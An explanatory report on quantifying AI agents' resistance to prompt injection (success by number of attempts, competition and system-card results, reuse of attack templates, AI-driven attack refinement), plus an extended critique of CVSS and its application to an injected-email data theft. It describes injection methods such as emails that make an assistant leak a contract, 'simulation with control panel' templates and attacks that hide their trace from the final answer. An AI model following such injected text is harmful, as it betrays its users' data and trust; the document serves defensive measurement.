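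Dehghantanha and Homayoun count each arrow as 1 unless the analyst specifies otherwise. A better length is −ln p, where p is the probability that the step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route is the one most likely to succeed. In the example, the email route has a length of about 3.9 and the web route about 4.6. However, this method requires a measured success rate for each step.

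The older time-to-compromise work had a similar solution. In *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006) drew a "compromise graph" whose nodes are stages of an attack, and used their time estimates to compare routes through it. An unweighted distance for agents leaves out such estimates.

### Attempts, hours and money

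Researchers who test an agent's resistance by attacking it need a unit for measuring effort. Attempts are the easiest to count, but the definition of an attempt varies between studies. It might be a single email or a conversation in which the attacker replies ten times.

Changing what counts as an attempt can change the success rate a great deal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants saw how the agent responded to an injection before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which judges accepted 8,648 as successful. The success rate was therefore 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. The paper reports the rate per attempt, which is the better guide to effort because it includes the failures that participants discarded.

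Hours of expert work include the thinking between attempts. If an expert studies a model for a day and succeeds on the third try, the number of attempts makes the attack look easier than it was. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures jailbreaks in hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a whole range of forbidden requests, in two models released six months apart. For biological misuse, they needed about 10 minutes with the first model and more than 7 hours with the second.

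The 7 hours can't be applied to the email assistant, because those experts were trying to overcome refusals and filters designed for dangerous biology and could see each reply immediately. Someone injecting an email might want only a contract, which the assistant is allowed to open. Two lessons do carry over. Better safeguards can multiply an expert's work, in this case by about 40. The hours are also the time needed to find a method, and someone who already has it can reuse it in minutes.

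The hours needed to compromise an agent depend heavily on who is attacking it. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the competition's results. An estimate from a few experts could therefore change considerably if one were replaced.

Different attack methods can be compared by their cost in money, because an attacker can spend it on people, software or computing. Money is also the easiest unit for an owner to compare with the value of what the agent protects. If an automated attempt costs two cents and works 0.5% of the time, a success costs $4 on average, far less than most confidential contracts are worth.

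Competition prizes can be a misleading guide to the price of compromising an agent. A 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes and received more than 62,000 successful attacks, or less than $3 for each. That figure covers the organisers' spending but not the many unpaid hours participants put in. Participants also had free access to the agents and may have enjoyed the work or wanted the reputation.

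### How success builds up over repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The average number of attempts needed is 100. This is the exponential model of break-ins with attempts in place of hours, and it also assumes that the chance of success stays constant.

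That assumption usually fails because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The table describes a hypothetical test with 100 scenarios, each with its own task, tools and attacker's goal. It shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attack has succeeded. In all three cases, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average.

| How the 1% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
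|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 1% chance | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Ten scenarios have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| One scenario always fails to resist, the rest always resist | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test that makes one attempt per scenario can't distinguish these cases. In the first, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. In the last, repeated attempts don't help, and the owner should find and fix the one bad scenario. The average number of attempts needed is also meaningless in the last case, because an attacker in the other 99 scenarios would never succeed. Reporting the share of scenarios compromised within 1, 10 and 100 attempts is more informative, much as doctors report the share of patients alive after one year and after five.

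Real scenarios vary nearly this much. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested an agent using the small open model gpt-oss-20b with 50 attacks in each of 21 scenarios. The success rate was above 70% in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% in five, and below 20% in nine. A single rate can't describe both the seven easiest scenarios, where an attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average, and the three hardest, where all 50 attacks failed.

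If each scenario has its own fixed chance of being compromised on each attempt, and p is the average of those chances, the share of scenarios compromised after k attempts is between p and 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an average of 1% and 100 attempts, that is between 1% and 63%.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can exceed the ceiling, because the chance of success then rises with each attempt. The chance can also fall, because repeating the same text adds less than sending different texts, and a provider may close the attacker's account after the first few failures.

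### What two public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition in 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents based on 22 models. The competition had 44 scenarios, including one in which the agent acted as a medical clerk and must not reveal other patients' records. Participants broke every model in every scenario at least once. Indirect injections worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

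Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. One query broke a model's rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. After ten queries, most models had failed in nearly all of the scenarios. This roughly matches the formula, since ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once 89% of the time.

The texts used in these ten attempts had already worked on at least one model, and the count excludes the many failures that came before. The result therefore doesn't show how many attempts an attacker starting from nothing would need. In McQueen's terms, the test measured an attacker with exploits ready to use. It is good evidence of how quickly such an attacker succeeds, even against models that were not in the competition, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

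The competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised was harder for attackers in one respect, because an injection usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also leave no sign of it in the final answer. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the total number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts.

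That straight line combines all the scenarios and counts repeated successes in the same one, so it doesn't show that the chance of success was constant. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main competition. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13.

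Some of this gap arises because participants chose which scenarios to attack, so some received more attempts than others. Even so, the successes were far more concentrated than they would be if every attempt had the same chance of succeeding. The 0.5% figure probably understates the danger for an owner whose use of the agent resembles one of the 13 scenarios, and may overstate it for an owner whose use resembles one of the other 24.

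Both competitions also gave attackers advantages that real attackers often lack. In the second, for example, participants saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But participants could not continue the conversation after the agent replied, so the rates do not cover longer attacks.

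### Results by number of attempts in system cards

A system card describes a new model's abilities and the tests its developer ran on it. VentureBeat reported that the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave prompt injection success rates by number of attempts. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

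If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding within eight attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 200. The measured success rate rose much more slowly, so all 200 attempts must have failed in some scenarios. The two final percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards reduced the number of scenarios compromised within 200 attempts by three, from 11 to 8.

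The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but this doesn't establish that the chance of success is zero. If attempts are independent and each has a 1.5% chance of success, 200 in a row will still fail about 5% of the time. This makes 1.5% the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence, and a longer run of failures lowers it. For 6,000 failed attempts against one AI assistant, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.05%. These limits apply only to more attacks of the same kind by similar people, and Willison (2026) pointed out that 6,000 failures offer no guarantee against a more sophisticated approach.

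More recent models resist attacks better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But the rate after 15 attempts is little evidence of how often a persistent attacker would succeed. After 1,000 attempts, it would rise to about 74% if all scenarios were equally difficult, but stay at 2.0% if 2% of scenarios were easy and the others impossible.

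A success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of environments. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, and reported a 1.4% success rate with its newest safeguards. That is a share of all attempts, so the share of environments compromised could be higher. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in about 76% of environments. The true share may be much lower, but the published rate isn't enough to calculate it.

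Few developers publish enough information to plot attack success against the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in 2026. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services. Google's documents for Gemini 3 had no injection results, and Meta's had none by number of attempts. A buyer could not use these documents to compare how well the companies' models resist a persistent attacker. Even with more results, the tests might differ too much for a fair comparison.

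Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running each case several times and counting it as a failure if any attack succeeds. This reflects the attacker's position better than an average does. The result has to include the number of runs, because extra runs can make the agent look worse but never better.

### Why a measured time expires

Even a careful measurement of how long it takes to compromise an agent becomes outdated when attackers share a method. The first attacker may spend days finding text that works, but others can then copy it. In McQueen's model, copying moves an attacker from the second process to the first. The formula can represent this only through the number of ready-to-use exploits, which the analyst sets in advance for each skill level.

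Attack texts are particularly easy to reuse because an attacker can often replace the request and leave the rest alone. Zou and colleagues describe one such template that got Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. In the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel so that the model would treat the injected text as having special authority.

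Sharing also changed the results during the competition. For two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes began to accumulate faster at about the time participants discovered templates that worked widely. An average over the whole contest combines the slow period before such a discovery with the fast period after it, but an attacker who arrives later faces only the fast period.

Attacks can transfer well from one model to another but not in the other direction. The attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Some attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model where they had first worked. Sharing an attack's text can therefore raise the chance that each attempt succeeds, but an attacker may still need more than one.

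Attackers who use AI also shorten the time by running many attempts at once. If an attack needs 200 attempts, a person making one every two minutes takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Software that runs 100 two-minute attempts at once finishes in 4 minutes. Both need the same number of attempts, so that number remains useful for longer than a time in hours.

But AI can also reduce the number of attempts needed by writing better injections. Hofer and colleagues tested a method in which one model writes an injection, reads the target agent's response, and revises the text, while another model scores its progress. More capable attacking models generally produced more effective injections, though some with strong safety training refused to help. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, this method succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for a method that adjusts the text using the target's internal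 calculations. Attempt counts measured with last year's attacking model may overstate how many attempts this year's model would need.

Hofer and colleagues found that attacks they had optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker who wants to break a leading model may have to practise on that model. The provider could then notice thousands of suspicious attempts and close the account, which is not possible when someone practises on a downloaded model.

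Developers can also make an old measurement too pessimistic by releasing a more resistant model. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the same collection of previously successful attacks on two of Google's models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Many attacks that worked on the older model would have failed on the newer one, even if the assistant's owner had changed nothing else.

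## How CVSS scores a vulnerability and what its critics have shown

Few organisations can run attack experiments on every flaw they know about, and a large company may know of thousands. Security teams usually start with each flaw's CVSS score when deciding which to fix first. The score normally accompanies a CVE record, a public entry that gives the flaw a unique number. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, took over CVSS from a US advisory council in 2005. It released version 4.0 in November 2023, but much CVSS research concerns earlier versions, and many published scores still use version 3.1.

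### Eleven judgements about one flaw

An analyst scores a flaw by choosing a value for each of eleven base metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) defines these as properties that stay the same over time and for every user. The last column of the table applies them to an example from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). In the example, an operating system reveals the administrator's password to anyone with an ordinary account who sends it a specially written request.

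| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Values, most severe first | Password flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Local |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must get around a built-in defence | Low, High | Low |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Whether success depends on other conditions, such as timing | None, Present | None |
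| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High | Low |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to take part | None, Passive, Active | None |
| VC, VI, VA | Harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system | High, Low, None | High for all three |
| SC, SI, SA | The same three harms to other systems | High, Low, None | None for all three |

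All three harms to the flawed system are rated High because the attacker can log out, log back in as the administrator and do anything. If a web server revealed the same administrator password to a stranger, the analyst would count only the loss of confidentiality, unless they had reason to believe the stranger could reach a login prompt.

The analyst records these choices in a *vector string*, which gives the CVSS version and then each metric's abbreviation with the first letter of its value. The string for the password flaw begins `CVSS:4.0/AV:L/AC:L/AT:N` and continues through the rest of the table.

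This flaw scores 8.5. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the string with it, so that readers can see which judgements produced the score.

### From expert rankings to a number

With the optional metrics included, about 15 million vectors are possible, too many for anyone to rank. FIRST therefore used five sets of metrics to sort them into 270 groups called MacroVectors.

| Set of metrics | Levels | Level of the password flaw |
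|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector, Privileges Required, User Interaction | 3 | Middle |
| Attack Complexity, Attack Requirements | 2 | Most severe |
| Harm to the flawed system, and how much its owner would mind | 5 | Most severe |
| Harm to other systems, including injury to people | 3 | Least severe |
| Whether attackers are known to use the flaw | 3 | Most severe, by default |

Each group is one combination of levels, and 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 is 270. FIRST then turned the groups into scores in four steps:

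1. Experts compared groups with one another and judged which was more severe.
2. An algorithm converted these judgements into points, as the Elo system does with the results of chess games. The gap between two groups' points predicts how often an expert would call the higher one more severe. On the usual chess scale, a gap of 100 points means 64% of the time.
3. Five members of the CVSS working group, which has more than 30, marked where the ranking should pass from Low to Medium, from Medium to High and from High to Critical. FIRST averaged their choices.
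4. Software merged groups with similar points until they fitted the scores available under each label, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for High.

This produced a table with one score for each group. The most severe vectors in a group receive that score, and the rest receive slightly less:

score = M − (1/n) Σ gᵢ × (sᵢ / dᵢ)

Here M is the group's score. For each set of metrics i, gᵢ is the drop in score to the next group down, sᵢ is the number of steps from the group's most severe vector down to the flaw's vector, and dᵢ is the largest number of steps possible within the group. The sum covers the n sets that have a lower group.

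The password flaw belongs to a group with a score of 8.7. Its Attack Vector is Local, which is two steps below the Network value in one of the group's most severe vectors (Network to Adjacent to Local), and this lowers the score by 0.2 to 8.5. That vector also includes slight harm to other systems, while the flaw causes none, but this difference doesn't lower the score because the set of metrics for such harm has no lower group.

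### Adjusting for attackers and surroundings

Vendors and public databases normally provide only the base score. FIRST expects organisations that use the software to adjust this score with two other groups of metrics.

The *threat* group has a single metric, Exploit Maturity. Its value is Attacked if someone has reported an attack or if a ready-made attack tool exists, Proof-of-Concept if only demonstration code is public, and Unreported otherwise. If the analyst leaves it blank, the calculation uses Attacked.

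The *environmental* metrics let an organisation replace any base value with one that fits its own network, and state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for the system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* applies several such changes in turn to a flaw that gives a stranger complete control of a network device.

| Local circumstances | Metric changed | Score |
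|---|---|---|
| None considered | None | 9.3 |
| A firewall protects the device | Attack Vector, from Network to Adjacent | 8.7 |
| An intrusion prevention system also recognises the attack | Attack Complexity, from Low to High | 7.7 |
| The device is also available only some of the time | Attack Requirements, from None to Present | 7.7 |

A suffix shows which metrics went into a score. CVSS-B uses only the base metrics, while CVSS-BTE also uses the threat and environmental metrics.

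### Do the categories support the arithmetic?

The criticism with the widest consequences is that CVSS does arithmetic on categories that can only be ranked. *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Jonathan Spring and others, made this case against version 3. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), by Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, summarizes the earlier paper's claim that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

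Version 3.1 assigned each value a weight and multiplied the weights together. It had eight base metrics, and the password flaw would have scored as follows:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83

The 0.56 is the weight for High harm. The last four numbers in the second line are the weights for a Local attack, Low complexity, Low privileges and no user interaction. The two results add up to 7.71, which CVSS rounds up to 7.8, a High severity rating.

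The weight for a Local attack had to lie between 0.2 for Physical and 0.62 for Adjacent, but the definitions did not require it to be 0.55. A weight of 0.30 would keep the categories in the same order but give the flaw a score of 6.9, or Medium.

The developers chose the weights to match expert judgment. Manion (2017), a contributor to CVSS, said in the talk *Desperately Seeking Severity* that experts ranked flaws and then created mathematics to fit. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a 2022 draft, checked the fit. Scores were on average 0.13 points, and at most 0.40 points, away from the nearest scoring system that agreed completely with the experts' recorded opinions. This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, since a very different set would have fitted worse, but it shows only that the equation reproduces what its maintainers believed about severity.

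Version 4.0 addresses more of the criticism by dropping the weights. Experts only have to say which of two groups is worse, and Elo points make the gaps between groups meaningful. However, most of that meaning is lost because FIRST fits the groups into the old ranges for Low, Medium, High and Critical, with a separate scale for each label. A step from 6.8 to 6.9 therefore does not necessarily represent the same difference in expert opinion as a step from 8.8 to 8.9. The final score is still only a ranking, so an average of several CVSS scores has no clear meaning.

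CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, implements CVSS version 4.0 without the numerical score. It treats the groups as a decision table and takes the severity label directly from the table.

A ranking can also look more precise than it is. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) points out that FIRST designed version 3.1 scores to be accurate to within half a point. Spring and colleagues calculate that, if errors follow a bell curve, a flaw scored 8.9 has a 60% chance of being High and a 40% chance of being Critical. In its draft, NIST measured the acceptable deviation at 0.20 instead, which would lower the chance of Critical to about 31%. In either case, a policy that gives staff three days to fix a 9.0 and a month to fix an 8.9 relies on a difference in scores that is too small to be reliable.

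### Do analysts agree with one another?

Even a well-founded formula gives unreliable scores if analysts choose different inputs. Wunder and colleagues tested how consistently analysts score flaws with version 3.1. They first discussed CVSS with three experienced users and surveyed 18 more to find common types of flaw on which analysts might disagree. In the main study, 196 CVSS users each scored a few flaws from a set of ten. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again.

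Participants disagreed about Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope for some of the most widespread types of flaw, including cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in visitors' browsers. Scope is a version 3.1 metric for whether an attack affects components beyond the flawed one's security boundary. In the follow-up, 68% of participants gave a different severity label than they had before.

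The 68% is the share of people who changed at least one label, not the share of labels that changed. The researchers had planned for four flaws per person. If each person rated four, and each label was equally likely to change independently of the others, about 25% of the labels changed. Ratings that change a quarter of the time with the same analyst are still unreliable, but much less so than if 68% of them changed. Wunder and colleagues also picked flaws and metrics that experts considered troublesome, so the rate may be lower for a typical flaw.

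Earlier studies chose flaws differently and also found disagreement. According to Wunder and colleagues, Holm and Afridi (2015) asked 384 people to score flaws under CVSS version 2, and 38% of their evaluations differed in severity from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Allodi and others (2020) found that computer science students were less accurate than security experts and security students, but that the more knowledgeable groups' scores also varied widely.

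Professional organisations disagree too. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for KrCERT/CC as of 11/04/2023* (2023) compared the South Korean response team's scores with NIST's. The two matched on 261 of 320 metric values, or 81.6%. In one case, the Korean team rated an attack as High complexity and NIST's analyst rated it Low, because the analyst could find no race condition or secret that an attacker would have to overcome. A version 3.1 score depends on eight values, so if the disagreements were spread at random, both organisations would choose the same eight values for only about 20% of flaws.

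Training may not solve the problem. Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with the metrics than with an analyst's experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of participants had never read. Although 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful. A rough rating that takes five minutes can still separate a trivial flaw from a disastrous one.

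FIRST responded by changing the metrics that had caused trouble. Version 4.0 removes Scope and rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. It also splits Attack Complexity into two metrics, so that having to defeat a defence is scored separately from having to repeat an attack until the timing is right. FIRST also added guidance on situations that analysts had found ambiguous.

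These changes make the questions clearer, but analysts still have to decide where one system ends and another begins. FIRST's guide uses eleven examples to explain how. A flaw in a virtual machine that exposes files on its host counts as harm to another system, but a flaw in a PDF reader that exposes other files on the same computer does not.

The new Attack Requirements metric is itself ambiguous. In its specification, FIRST tells analysts to assume that a system is already in whatever configuration the attack needs. But in an example that the security consultancy Assured quotes, FIRST sets Attack Requirements to Present because the web server nginx must have been built with a particular module. Two careful analysts could follow different parts of the guidance and reach different scores.

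### How many different scores are there?

CVSS has only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0, so many flaws must share a score. Critics also object that real flaws are spread unevenly across those scores. Wunder and colleagues cite a study by Gallon (2011) of 40,026 flaws from 1999 to 2009, which found that most had Medium scores under version 2. A Medium rating is therefore little help in deciding which of them to fix first.

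The eleven base metrics in version 4.0 allow 104,976 combinations, compared with 2,592 for the eight in version 3.1, but this makes less difference to published scores than it might seem. If an analyst leaves the threat and environmental metrics blank, the defaults allow only 36 of the 270 groups. The number of levels falls from three to one for known attacks, from three to two for harm to other systems and from five to three for harm to the flawed system, which leaves 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 1 groups. Small adjustments within groups then spread the scores out somewhat.

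FIRST replies that this should be judged by how often each vector occurs in practice, not by counting possible vectors. In April 2023 there were fewer than 200,000 CVE records, so most of the 15 million vectors will never describe a real flaw. FIRST says only data on actual assessments can show how often each vector occurs. This is a fair response, but it leaves open whether version 4.0 spreads real flaws more evenly.

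In its specification, FIRST also set the goal that every change in a metric should move the score by at least 0.1 "where possible". The network device is one case where it isn't possible. Once Attack Complexity is High, the flaw is in the lower of the two levels for that set of metrics, and the formula ignores any set that has no lower level. A further change to Attack Requirements therefore has no effect, and the score stays at 7.7 whether the attacker faces one obstacle or two.

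When experts can't tell which of two flaws is worse, giving both the same score is more honest than separating them by a decimal. The shared score is less reasonable for the network device, because an attacker who must defeat a defence and also wait for the right moment plainly has a harder task than one who must only defeat the defence.

### Does a high score predict an attack?

In a 2014 case-control study, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score reduced risk no more than picking flaws at random. This is evidence against the common practice of treating severity scores as a measure of risk, which assumes that attackers will use the flaws with the highest scores. The study compared the scores of flaws that attackers had exploited with those of similar flaws that had no record of attacks. Published demonstration code was a significantly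 better guide to risk than the CVSS score, and the sale of an exploit on the black market was the best.

Exploitation data include only attacks that security companies detect, so some of the comparison flaws may also have been attacked. Even so, the result fits with the rarity of exploitation. FIRST estimates in its guide for consumers that only 3% to 5% of CVEs have known exploits. Manion's figures show that 33% of all flaws in the NVD had High scores under version 2. Even if every flaw with a known exploit had a High score, only about 9% to 15% of the High flaws would have known exploits.

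The High group is also too large to fix quickly. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* cites research that found the median organisation can fix about 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. If a third of them are High, a team that goes by the score still has to choose among more than twice as many flaws as it can fix in that time.

FIRST's main reply is its warning not to use the base score alone to assess risk. This reply is incomplete because the score also reflects some likelihood, not only severity. FIRST's specification rates network attacks as more severe because more people could carry them out, which is a reason to expect more attacks rather than greater harm from each one.

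In response, version 4.0 strengthens the effect of the threat metric and labels scores that use it. FIRST considers a CVSS-BTE score "much closer" to risk than a base score. The default setting weakens this response, because a blank threat metric still counts as Attacked. Manion had already objected that, under version 3, leaving the metric blank had the same effect as confirming that a worm was using the flaw. Unless somebody looks up the evidence for each flaw, all of them are scored as if they were under attack, although at least 95% have no known exploit.

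### Chained flaws and missing context

CVSS rates one flaw at a time, but an attacker may need to combine several. FIRST's guide gives an example with two flaws. The first has the same vector as the password flaw, so the password flaw can stand in for it here. The second scores 5.3 by itself. It lets an outsider run code on the same machine, but only if a user takes part, and its effects are minor. An outsider who combines the two can use the second flaw to get limited access to the machine, then use the password flaw to obtain the administrator's password and take over.

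FIRST lets an analyst score the chain by combining the easier attack conditions of one flaw with the greater harm of the other, which gives 8.7. That is only 0.2 more than the score for the password flaw alone, even though exploiting that flaw alone requires an account on the machine, while anyone on the internet can start the chain. An organisation that can't fix the password flaw quickly has a strong reason to fix the flaw scored 5.3, but it can't tell this from the separate scores.

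FIRST's guidance on scoring chained vulnerabilities is better than none, but chaining is not a formal metric in CVSS. The method doesn't lower the score for each extra flaw an attacker needs, so a chain of five could score the same as a chain of two. The analyst also has to notice that two flaws are present on the same system, which usually only the system's owner can know.

*Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), by Spring and others, criticised CVSS for ignoring consequences for human life, for example when a flaw affects a medical device. Version 4.0 lets a hospital record that an attack could predictably cause a major injury or worse, which can raise the score. A vendor can also mark a flaw as a safety concern, but this does not change the score.

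Manion shows how much context can change CVSS scores. When CERT/CC scored flaws under version 2, it rated 47% High by base score, 27% after adding information about threats, and 8% after also considering the environment. Part of the last drop may come from a metric for how many of an organisation's systems had the flaw. FIRST removed that metric in version 3, so an organisation using version 4.0 might see a smaller change.

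### The National Vulnerability Database in 2026

Version 4.0 addresses the criticisms about risk and context only for organisations that fill in the extra metrics. Many rely on NIST's NVD, whose analysts assess only the base metrics.

In April 2026, NIST also stopped trying to add details such as severity scores to every flaw in its database. NIST (2026) said that submissions of new CVEs had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. According to SC Media, NIST now gives priority to flaws in the US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, in software that federal agencies use, and in software classed as critical. The database still lists the rest, but NIST does not schedule them for analysis. It has moved its backlog of flaws from before March 2026 into this unscheduled group.

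NIST based this selection on evidence of attacks and the importance of the software, much as critics of CVSS recommend. It could not have used severity, because it would have had to score every flaw first.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the organisation that submitted a flaw has already supplied one. This avoids duplicate work, but it removes a second opinion on scores that often come from the vendor of the flawed product. Comparisons like the one with the Korean team also depend on two organisations scoring the same flaws. Users can still ask NIST to score a particular flaw.

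### Estimating the probability of exploitation

CVSS base scores are poor predictors of whether attackers will exploit a flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, estimates the probability that they will do so within the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model trained on past attacks to identify which characteristics of a flaw, such as public exploit code, tend to precede exploitation. FIRST updates the estimates every day.

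EPSS probabilities can be added together, unlike CVSS severity scores. If a company has 200 flaws with a 1% probability each, it can expect attackers somewhere to exploit about two of them in the next month. Anyone can also check the estimates against what happens, because about one in ten of the flaws rated at 10% should be exploited. In FIRST's own comparisons, choosing flaws by EPSS catches a large share of the exploited ones with far less patching than fixing everything above a CVSS threshold.

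EPSS covers only part of risk. It estimates the probability of exploitation anywhere, so its estimate is the same for every organization, and it doesn't include the harm an attack would do. Multiplying that probability by a CVSS score doesn't give an expected loss, because a score of 8 doesn't mean twice the harm of a 4. The model is also trained on detected attacks, which probably makes it better at forecasting mass campaigns than a single careful intrusion. And it needs a CVE record, so it can't estimate the danger from a weakness that nobody has catalogued.

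### A decision in place of a number

Spring and colleagues want to replace the numerical score with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree. Each answer leads to another question until the analyst reaches an action. The questions include whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, how exposed the system is, and how an attack would affect people's safety and the organisation's mission.

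For example, under a tree for software suppliers, the supplier defers work on a flaw if nobody is known to be exploiting it, an attack would spread slowly and yield few resources, the attacker would gain only partial control, and the effect on safety would be minor. The most urgent outcome in the tree is for the supplier to act immediately.

SSVC uses different decision trees for different groups, because a company that writes patches faces different choices from one that installs them. The trees also include context in the main procedure, while CVSS covers it only in optional metrics. SSVC avoids the objection to the CVSS formula because it never adds or multiplies categories.

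The trees still depend on human judgement. Two analysts can disagree about whether an effect on safety is minor, just as they can about a CVSS metric. Somebody also has to choose the action at the end of each path, and an organisation could write a tree that consistently leads to bad decisions. Spring and colleagues describe their trees as hypotheses that need testing before anyone can justifiably rely on them. A label such as "defer" is also less informative than a probability when a team has time to fix only one of two flaws with the same label.

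Many adaptations of CVSS keep its base metrics and add more, and Spring and colleagues expect analysts to disagree about their scores too. AIVSS, the score for agents that starts from a CVSS score, is one of these adaptations.

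## Scoring attacks on language models and agents with CVSS

To give an agent's flaw a CVSS score, an analyst has to describe an injected email with metrics designed for coding mistakes. Scoring the theft of the contract in the email assistant example shows how much those metrics depend on the analyst's judgement. The example uses version 3.1 because the public records of agent flaws discussed below use it.

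| Base metric | Defensible values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | The email arrives over the internet |
| Attack Complexity | Low or High | The text may work only some of the time |
| Privileges Required | None | Anyone can send an email |
| User Interaction | None or Required | The user asks for a summary but never opens the email |
| Scope | Unchanged or Changed | It depends on where the vulnerable system ends |
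| Confidentiality | High | A stranger obtains a confidential contract |
| Integrity | None or Low | The assistant sends a message that the user never approved |
| Availability | None | Everything keeps working |

Four of the metrics have two defensible values each, which makes 16 possible vectors with scores from 5.3 to 9.3. Eight are Medium, seven are High and one is Critical, so an analyst could give the same theft any of these three ratings without breaking any rule.

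### Which system is vulnerable?

Scope depends on which system the analyst treats as vulnerable. If it is the model, where the failure happens, Scope is Changed, because the model stores no contracts and can't send email by itself, so the theft harms something outside it. If it is the whole application, including its tools and the user's credentials, Scope is Unchanged, because the assistant has only misused files it was already allowed to open. The mailbox is the least plausible candidate because it delivered a message correctly. A score of 7.5 with Scope Unchanged rises to 8.6 with Scope Changed.

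The analyst faces the same question in version 4.0, which scores harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. An assistant on a laptop resembles the PDF reader in FIRST's guide, so the theft would count as harm to the vulnerable system. The theft is harder to classify if the assistant fetches the contract from a separate cloud service.

### Does a request for a summary count as interaction?

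The model reads the attacker's email only because the user asked for a summary. Read literally, CVSS says User Interaction should be Required, because someone other than the attacker had to act. But the user never opened the email or clicked a link, and asking for summaries is a normal use of the assistant. Scoring it as None is useful because it lets the owner know that training staff to avoid suspicious messages won't help.

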